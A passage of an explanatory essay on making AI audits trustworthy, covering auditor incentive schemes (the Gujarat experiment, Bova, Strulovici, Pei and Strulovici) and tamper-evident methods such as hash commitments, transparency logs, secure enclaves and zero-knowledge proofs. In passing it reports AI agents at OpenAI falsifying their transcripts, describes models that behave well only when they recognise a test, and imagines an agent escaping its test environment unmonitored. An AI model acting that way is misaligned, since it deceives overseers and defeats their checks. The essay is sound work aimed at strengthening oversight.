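- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
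- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges took the same measurements again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually came about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

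Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, and these back-checks showed that the ordinary audits were inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

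The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, but back-checks found only 14% there.

#### Did the plants become cleaner?

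About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

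The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little if their auditor reported honestly. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

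Developers may respond in the same way. If a regulator acts only on extreme findings, honest audits will mostly change the behaviour of developers that expect extreme findings.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if auditors still win clients by being lenient, and an auditor assigned at random may skip the tests if the fee doesn't cover them.

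Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses started. But the bonuses began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

The back-checks worked because a plant keeps producing waste, so someone else can measure it ten days later. They would have revealed little about a single spill that had already washed away. An AI evaluation can be even easier to back-check, because a saved model stays the same between tests while a plant's emissions vary. A deployment incident is harder to back-check because, like a spill, it is a single event that may leave little to measure afterward.

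#### Could AI developers have auditors assigned to them?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. AI has so few specialists that a regulator might have only one or two suitable auditors for some kinds of test. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries for this reason, though these also give the auditor more time to grow sympathetic to the company.

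Back-checks wouldn't have to be expensive. Brundage and colleagues price a limited audit at $300,000–600,000. If a second auditor repeated one in five of these audits at the same cost, this would add an average of $60,000–120,000 per audit. In Gujarat, the extra cost was about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300.

The regulator permanently adopted part of the system. New guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to.

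### Paying auditors when they find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a government can defeat its own purpose by paying auditors for each unsafe developer they catch. In the model, the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Each auditor decides whether to invest in better tools, and developers see this decision before choosing how safe to be. The tools cost the auditor 1 unit of profit and raise its chance of catching an unsafe developer from zero to 60%.

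Suppose the government offers auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. Companies learn to behave safely whenever they face a well-equipped auditor, so that auditor catches no unsafe companies and loses the 1 unit it spent on tools. An auditor without the tools breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing in them, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a well-equipped auditor still has no unsafe companies to catch.

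Bova recommends paying every auditor 1.2 units and taking the money back from any auditor that misses an unsafe company. A well-equipped auditor deters unsafe behaviour, keeps the payment and earns 0.2 units after paying for its tools. An auditor without tools fails to deter the companies, loses the payment and earns nothing.

This works less well if companies act unsafely whatever the auditor does. A well-equipped auditor then keeps the payment only 36% of the time and loses about 0.57 units on average. Good auditors could therefore be slow to appear in an industry with widespread unsafe behaviour. Larger payments would help them appear sooner, but in the model such payments also lead auditors to slow down companies whose systems pose little risk. The benefits are smaller when there are only about ten companies, which is closer to the situation in advanced AI.

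The government also has to discover what auditors miss, because a poor auditor keeps the payment if a developer's unsafe behaviour stays hidden. Bova therefore wants governments to monitor AI incidents themselves. The model is about competence more than honesty, since its auditors may fail to detect unsafe behaviour but don't conceal it for a client.

### Who checks the checkers?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results might have weakened over a longer period if the back-checkers had started colluding with the auditors. Someone could check the back-checkers too, but that person might also be corrupt.

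Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

Strulovici explains why adding more layers of monitors may not solve the problem. Suppose an auditor who files a false report faces a $100,000 penalty. A monitor who finds proof must earn more than $100,000 for revealing it. Otherwise, the auditor could bribe the monitor to destroy the proof, and both would be better off. But a large reward gives the monitor a reason to invent an accusation, so a false accusation must carry an even larger penalty.

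If the next monitor in the chain would expose a false accusation only one time in three, the penalty for making one has to be at least twice the reward, which makes it more than $200,000. The next monitor's reward must then exceed $200,000 to prevent another bribe. The amounts double with each monitor, and by the tenth the penalty is more than $100 million. In Strulovici's analysis, the rewards have to grow without limit, which nobody can afford.

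The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested replacing the chain of monitors with a loop, in which three people monitor one another. Strulovici objects that this leaves out the possibility that they bribe one another.

A long chain of monitors is less necessary when outsiders can gather the evidence themselves. If a model is public, a university or a customer can repeat a test and contradict the last official monitor. Bribing that monitor is less useful because the truth may come out anyway. Outsiders can't check models this way if the developer uses them only internally.

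#### Testing auditors with faults that someone planted

A regulator can check an auditor more directly if it already knows the right answer. Strulovici cites Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), which proposes deliberately breaking a rule now and then to see whether the monitor notices. For example, an airport can send someone through security with a fake weapon. Because the airport arranged the violation, it doesn't need a second investigator to find out whether there was one.

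In AI, a regulator could commission a model with a hidden fault and give it to an auditor along with models without it. Including sound models would expose an auditor who reported a fault every time. Suppose the auditor examines 20 models, half of them faulty. Someone who guesses has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right, while an auditor who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance. But 20 limited audits at $300,000 each would cost $6 million, so the regulator would need to use shorter tests or spread the audits over several years.

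Strulovici says planted violations suit repeated tasks whose organiser can fake a violation with little expense or harm to society, keeps its promises and can't collude with the people it is testing. A deliberately dangerous AI model may be expensive or unsafe to make. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, in which case a good score would exaggerate the auditor's ability.

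An auditor that recognises a planted model can work hard on it and still be lenient with real clients, much as an AI system may behave well only when it recognises a test. The regulator would have to hide the fault in what looked like an ordinary audit of an important client to test the auditor's independence as well as its skill. That would normally require the client's help, and the client could warn the auditor.

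### Two auditors at the same time

A regulator could instead ask two auditors to test the same system separately and pay them if their reports agree. Strulovici doubted in 2020 that this would be reliable. The authority collecting the reports might have a preferred answer and secretly help the auditors coordinate on it. Investigators may also be unable to avoid meeting each other or the same witnesses. If there is only one piece of evidence to find, such as a murder weapon, two honest investigators can't both find it, so they would miss out on the bonus for agreement.

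That last problem doesn't arise when two auditors can each run a copy of the same model. But *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024) shows that paying auditors when their reports agree can fail if there is even a slight suspicion of bias.

In their example, a whole number, starting from 0, is drawn at random. If it is 0, which we can suppose has a 1% chance, the first auditor is strongly biased towards one answer, say "safe". Otherwise, the first auditor is unbiased. The first auditor learns only whether the number is 0, 1–2, 3–4 and so on, and the second learns only whether it is 0–1, 2–3 and so on. These clues represent the private hints that people pick up about each other's motives.

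If the second auditor learns that the number is 0 or 1, it thinks the first is slightly more likely than not to be biased. A biased colleague will write "safe" whatever the facts, so the second auditor is better off writing "safe" without testing. If the first auditor learns that the number is 1 or 2, it knows that it is unbiased but thinks the second has probably received the clue "0 or 1", so it writes "safe" too. The same reasoning applies to 2–3, 3–4 and every later pair.

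Even if the number is 100 and both auditors know that neither is biased, they both write "safe" without testing anything. This is the only equilibrium, however small the original chance of bias.

#### A way to confess

Pei and Strulovici get round this by giving each auditor three possible answers. Suppose that, before any testing, a system has a 40% chance of being safe. Each auditor privately tells the regulator "unsafe", "I am confident it is safe" or "I confess that I want it approved". The regulator approves the system unless at least one auditor answers "unsafe". A confession therefore has the same effect on the decision as a confident answer, but the pay is different. For a test that costs $50,000, the payments to each auditor could be:

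| This auditor's answer | Other auditor is confident | Other auditor answers "unsafe" or confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that it is safe | $1 million | Nothing |
| "Unsafe", or a confession | Nothing | $700,000 |

Suppose an auditor wants the system approved but hasn't tested it. If the other auditor is honest, claiming to be confident earns the biased auditor $400,000 on average, while confessing earns $420,000. Both answers have the same effect on the decision, so the biased auditor does better by confessing than by imitating an honest finding.

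This stops the suspicion from spreading. Suppose an honest auditor thinks there is just over a 50% chance that the other is biased and will confess. If a test shows the system is safe, a confident answer earns about $498,000 on average, compared with $352,000 for answering "unsafe". The test has a 40% chance of giving this result, so the extra $146,000 is worth about $58,000 before testing, enough to cover the cost. Under a simple bonus for agreement, the same auditor would have ignored the facts.

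In this example, two honest auditors would earn an average of $820,000 each for $50,000 of work. Pei and Strulovici don't calculate the smallest payments that would be enough.

Their scheme works only if bias is rare. They prove that if bias is common, no scheme can guarantee decisions that depend on the facts. And if auditors care only about their pay, any scheme with a limited number of possible answers also has an equilibrium in which nobody tests anything. Under their scheme, honest testing can withstand small doubts, but only if auditors already expect it of each other.

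Pei and Strulovici also assume that auditors don't care which answer they give, apart from its effect on the decision and their pay. This is reasonable if the answers stay secret. But an AI auditor does care if it publishes a report under its own name and hopes the developer will hire it again. For the assumption to hold, the regulator would have to hide each auditor's answer from the developer, which is difficult when one "unsafe" answer can block a release.

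### Auditors who value the truth

All these schemes are easier to run if some auditors are honest and the others know it, because the organiser can then check the other auditors' reports against the honest ones, as with the two doping laboratories. Suppose a trusted institute repeats one in five audits, chosen at random. To deter an auditor who could gain $100,000 by softening a report, the penalty would have to be at least $500,000 if the institute contradicted the report.

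The trusted investigator needs evidence to examine. If a developer has deleted the model before the investigator arrives, even an honest investigator can't expose anyone. The investigator also needs access. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't rely on developers for funding, but it still couldn't test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release without Anthropic's consent. A government body may have its own reasons to be lenient, such as wanting AI companies to invest in the country.

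Strulovici suggests careful selection, ethical education and professional oaths as ways to find or produce honest investigators. He expects oaths to be more common where evidence runs out, and notes that witnesses swear to tell the truth in court while physicists don't when they publish. He also suggests involving many ordinary people, as juries do, because their interests are closer to the public's. This is harder for AI audits, which need expert knowledge.

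#### Do people tell the truth when lying pays?

Strulovici's main results assume that nobody values the truth for its own sake. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) tested how experts behave when they can gain only a reputation for being well informed. In their laboratory experiment, a reporter saw the colour of a ball's outer shell, blue or orange, and sent a message about it. Each ball also had a hidden core, also blue or orange. In one kind of urn the shell and core always matched, and in the other the shell revealed nothing about the core.

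The reporter didn't know which kind of urn the ball came from. An evaluator saw the message and then the core, and estimated how likely the reporter's information was to be good. The reporter wanted this estimate to be as high as possible.

When most cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell has a reason to lie. Suppose that 80% of cores are blue, the two kinds of urn are equally likely, and half the shells in the uninformative urn are orange. After the reporter sees an orange shell, there is still a 57% chance that the core is blue. If the evaluator takes messages at face value, the reporter will therefore probably look better informed by saying "blue".

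When lying was to participants' advantage, most of their reports were false, but about a third were truthful, even after they had gained experience. Some participants told the truth whether or not it benefited them. This suggests that it is too pessimistic to assume that nobody cares about telling the truth.

Meloso and colleagues think the way evaluators judged reporters could explain some of the truthful reports, even from people who didn't mind lying. When the theory predicted that every reporter would say "blue", evaluators should have learned nothing from the message and kept their judgement at 50%. Instead, they gave an average of 56% when the core turned out to be blue and 30% when it was orange. A wrong answer therefore hurt a reporter more than the theory predicted, which made lying less profitable.

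These participants reported the colour of a ball and had no client to please or career to protect. The evaluator also saw the core every time, whereas Strulovici's impossibility result assumes there is no later revelation of this kind. Meloso and colleagues suggest that experts might report more truthfully if their past accuracy were easier to see. For AI auditors, this would mean publishing each conclusion and keeping the model, so that someone could later find out who had been right.

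## Records and computations that are hard to fake

In Strulovici's model, an investigator can write a false report as easily as a true one, because later investigators see only the report. Developers and auditors can use cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, to make some false reports almost impossible to produce. If a developer can get a signed pass only by running a model that passes the test, a favourable report is harder to produce when the system is unsafe, so an auditor can learn from it.

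A developer that can't fake a passing result may still be able to hide its failures. Economists use the term "hard evidence" for evidence that people can withhold but can't forge. Preventing both forgery and withholding takes several techniques, some much closer to practical use than others.

### Fingerprints published before a test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 fingerprint, or to find two files with the same one.

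Before running a test, a developer can compute fingerprints of the model's weights, the test items and the analysis plan, which sets the number of runs and the pass mark. It then publishes the dated fingerprints somewhere it can't later edit them. This is called a cryptographic commitment. After the test, an auditor who receives the files recomputes the fingerprints and checks that they match. The developer needs to add random characters to a short file before computing its fingerprint, because outsiders could otherwise test guesses about what the file says. For example, if they knew that the plan set a pass mark of either 95% or 99%, they could compute the fingerprint of each version and see which one matched.

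The plan's fingerprint stops the developer from lowering the pass mark after seeing the score. The model's fingerprint makes it harder for the developer to give auditors a safer model than the one it sells. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version of a model an identifier that discloses nothing about it. A fingerprint can serve as this identifier, and the developer can't secretly reassign it to a different model.

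An auditor can also commit to a secret test before receiving the model. If the developer later complains that the auditor chose the questions to embarrass it, the auditor can show that the questions were fixed beforehand.

But an outsider who sends questions over the internet can't see which weights produce the answers. The developer could commit to one model and answer with another, so fingerprints are enough only if the auditor can run the weights itself. A developer could also commit to 20 analysis plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results.

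### Registering every run

A register exposes the other 19 plans. Before each run, the developer adds a numbered entry with the fingerprints of the model, test and plan, then fills in the result afterwards. If the developer leaves out a result it dislikes, everyone can see the gap.

In the opening example, 90% of safe developers and 30% of unsafe ones could send a favourable report, and receiving one raised an auditor's confidence from 60% to 82%. Suppose that these percentages are instead the chances that safe and unsafe systems pass a test, and that nobody can forge a pass. If each developer can secretly run the test four times and publish the best result, 76% of unsafe systems will get at least one pass, and the auditor's confidence should rise to only 66%. With ten runs it should rise to only 61%, barely above the original 60%, even though every published pass is genuine.

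With a complete register, the developer can't choose which results to publish. Bird and Frug's condition for blocking learning therefore can't hold if safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. Even if the test is right only 60% of the time, about 65 registered results are enough to tell a safe system from an unsafe one with 95% reliability.

It is hard to ensure that a register is complete when developers run tests on their own computers. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks a company's computing power to check that it was used as the company says. This is technically difficult and better suited to finding a large secret training run than a small test. Suppose a developer's chips process a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, and the accounts cover 99.9% of them. The remaining billion would be enough for 1,000 secret runs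 of a test that uses a million tokens.

An auditor can close part of this gap by keeping the test secret. The developer then needs the auditor to run it, so the auditor can count the runs. But the developer can still practise on similar tests and submit the version of its model that did best.

### Logs in which later edits show

Nobody can register a deployment incident in advance, so investigators depend on software that records events as they happen. The software can make later edits detectable by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. Correcting entry 401 changes its fingerprint too, so every later entry would also have to be changed.

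An outsider who holds the fingerprint of entry 1,000 can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry without having seen the contents. Someone outside the developer must hold a copy of the fingerprint, because a developer with the only copy could rebuild the whole chain in moments. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of events unnoticed. It might also keep one version of the log for the auditor and another for the regulator, but the auditor and regulator can discover this by comparing fingerprints.

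A public log of this kind is called a transparency log. Many of these logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree, combining them in pairs to make new fingerprints until only one remains at the top. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the log's keeper needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints.

This would have helped when AI agents at OpenAI falsified their transcripts. If the recording software had immediately sent each entry's fingerprint somewhere the agents couldn't reach, later changes to the entries would have been obvious. The fingerprints wouldn't have exposed entries that were false when first written.

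A developer can still destroy the log, even if the law requires the developer to keep it. But outsiders who hold the last fingerprint know that the log existed, so they can penalise its loss. If the log survives, any number of people can read it years later and confirm that nobody has altered it since the fingerprint was published. Later investigators can therefore check earlier investigators' findings, even about an event that happened only once.

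### Hardware that signs the result

To show which model produced a score, a developer can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also contains a secret number, built in when it was made, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the chip's maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

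Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that uses enclaves to tie a score to a particular model:

1. The enclave starts up with publicly available software, creates a new encryption key and attests to both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test.
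3. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and calculates one overall score.
4. It signs a statement that contains the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
5. When customers use the model, it runs in another enclave, which first checks the model's fingerprint against the published statement and stops if they differ.

The first four steps establish which weights produced the score. Without the fifth, the developer could still sell a different model. The fifth step is the most expensive because the developer has to run the enclave for every customer, not just for the audit.

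Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). They used Amazon enclaves without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, and had to compress the model to fit. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a difference of about 48 times. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.)

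Newer GPUs can form part of an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in such an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unpublished test prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used a public model in place of one of Anthropic's own.

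*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of the Google pilot. Both sides had to approve all the code before it ran, but each side's code might contain trade secrets. The method therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

They put the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 article, and they didn't measure it in the pilot. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, measured the overhead using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a newer Nvidia chip. The model took 74% longer to produce each token with one request at a time, and 35% longer with 64 at once. An auditor should probably plan for the measured figures, although the overhead will depend on the model and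 the equipment.

#### What enclave users still have to trust

The method fails if a chip's secret number leaks or its maker certifies a fake chip. Enclaves can also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues list several known attacks, including some that infer secrets from traces such as patterns in encrypted memory. Schambach and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis, but warn that an administrator of the software that manages a cloud service can sometimes log in to a protected machine with full control, so applications need their own protection.

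The software in the enclave could also leak data or misreport results. In the Google pilot's design, anyone can rebuild most of this software from its public source code and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation. One honest person who finds and publishes a mismatch is enough to reveal that the software was swapped. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users have to trust its maker.

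Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model. The evaluators therefore relied on the chip makers not to help Google, and on Google not to have found a flaw it could exploit on its own machines.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers. Suppose there are three kinds of chip, each with an independent 5% chance of having been broken. The chance that someone could forge all three results is about 1 in 8,000. But the model and the test have now been on all three kinds of chip, and the chance that at least one could leak them is about 14%.

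### Proving a score with mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could prove that a particular model gets a particular score without showing anyone the weights or relying on a chip maker.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe how a developer could prove a model's test score to an auditor. The auditor first chooses the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test items, so the developer can't adapt the model to those items. The developer runs the model on them and produces the score, along with a proof that each step of the calculation follows from the one before. The auditor's computer checks the proof in less than half a second.

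Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up benchmarks of separate parts of the calculation, using synthetic data, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

| Work | Method | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Enclave without a GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU, and 110 times slower |
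| Schambach and colleagues | Enclave with a GPU | 8 billion parameters | 35–74% more time per token |
| Trask and colleagues | Enclave with a GPU | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5%, not measured in the pilot |
| Liang and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, after about half an hour to commit to the weights |

At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test items of 512 tokens would take about 36 hours on one GPU, which is practical. Long texts are a much bigger problem. Softmax takes up more than half of the proving time for the smaller models, and its workload grows with the square of the text's length. A 100,000-token record of an AI agent's work is about 195 times as long as 512 tokens, so softmax alone would take about 38,000 times as long, or between ten and seventeen days.

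The proofs also apply to a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the version customers use. The proofs are secure only if a mathematical problem called the discrete logarithm is hard to solve. Someone who could solve it, for instance with a large enough quantum computer, could commit to one model and later claim to have committed to another.

### Secrets on both sides

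In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the developer keeps its weights secret but sees every test item, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. Trask and colleagues cite 2024 research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. They found that methods for external testing rarely protect the evaluator's information. An evaluator may want to keep its questions secret so that it can reuse them, or because they contain dangerous information, for instance about cyberattacks. Their example is ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark with a fully secret set of questions. Testers used only a "semi-private" set on OpenAI's o3, because they had to send the questions to OpenAI's computers.

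Of the methods described here, only the enclave keeps both sides' information secret. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the pilot's software, on tests that protect both developers and the owners of test data. NIST plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

This much secrecy has disadvantages. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see its own model's responses. A developer that gets a bad score this way can't examine the failures to correct them or dispute the scoring. And if the enclave releases only overall scores, the individual answers may go unread, so an auditor could miss a warning sign that the scoring rule didn't cover.

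An enclave also has to block most outgoing connections, or someone could use them to steal the model or the test. This makes it a poor place to test how an AI agent behaves on the real internet.

### What a sound record can't fix

All these methods can certify a bad test. A fingerprint of Anthropic's staff survey would have proved that nobody had changed the questions, including the one that couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance. If OpenAI had run its misconfigured HealthBench test in an enclave, the chip would have signed the wrong score. The chip would also sign an excellent score for a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

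A log contains only what its software is set to record. If an AI agent escapes its test environment by a route that nobody monitors, the log will omit the escape even if every fingerprint in it is correct. Numbered entries let an auditor detect that an event was deleted, but not that the software failed to record one.

False information can also enter a record at the start, as with a fabricated video. Strulovici adds that a laboratory can store DNA taken elsewhere and present it as coming from the crime scene. Later investigators would have to search for new samples, and there may be none left. A digital fingerprint of the video or the DNA data would prove only that the false evidence hadn't changed.

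How much a tamper-evident log helps therefore depends on how people would otherwise have cheated. In the earlier example, an auditor who thought a developer's log had an 80% chance of being genuine read in it that the system was safe, and became 83% confident that it was. Suppose that half of the possible forgeries would have been made by editing the log later, which the new log prevents. The chance that the log is genuine rises to 90%, and the auditor's confidence rises to 91%. The remaining doubt is about entries that were false from the start. To reduce it, the auditor needs independent evidence, such as a victim's own records. If developers who would have edited the log later now falsify it as they write it, the auditor gains nothing.

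### How far this is from the highest assurance level

At AAL-4, the highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception by a well-funded company. This would require tamper-evident logs across all the company's computers, as well as hardware that attests to what it is running. Auditors would also take apart samples of the chips to look for tampering, and independent teams would try to defeat the checks.

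The Google pilot was an advance on the trials of this kind of enclave test that Brundage and colleagues could cite in January 2026, which used only small models that weren't in commercial use. But the pilot tested one small model on machines with a single GPU each, and the largest AI models run on many GPUs at once. It also covered only what happened inside the enclave, while an AAL-4 audit has to cover the whole company. Someone could switch off a safety feature or carry out a model's weights on a USB stick, and Brundage and colleagues say it will be difficult to prove that nothing like this has happened.

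Proving how a company trained its models is even further from being practical. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with about 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and the model is less than a thousandth the size of the largest one in the table.

Brundage and colleagues suggest simpler ways to narrow the gap. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could continuously send auditors a small, agreed set of measurements from a data centre. These might show that the centre was still running the audited model and not training a new one. They also want rewards for employees who report computing power missing from the company's accounts.
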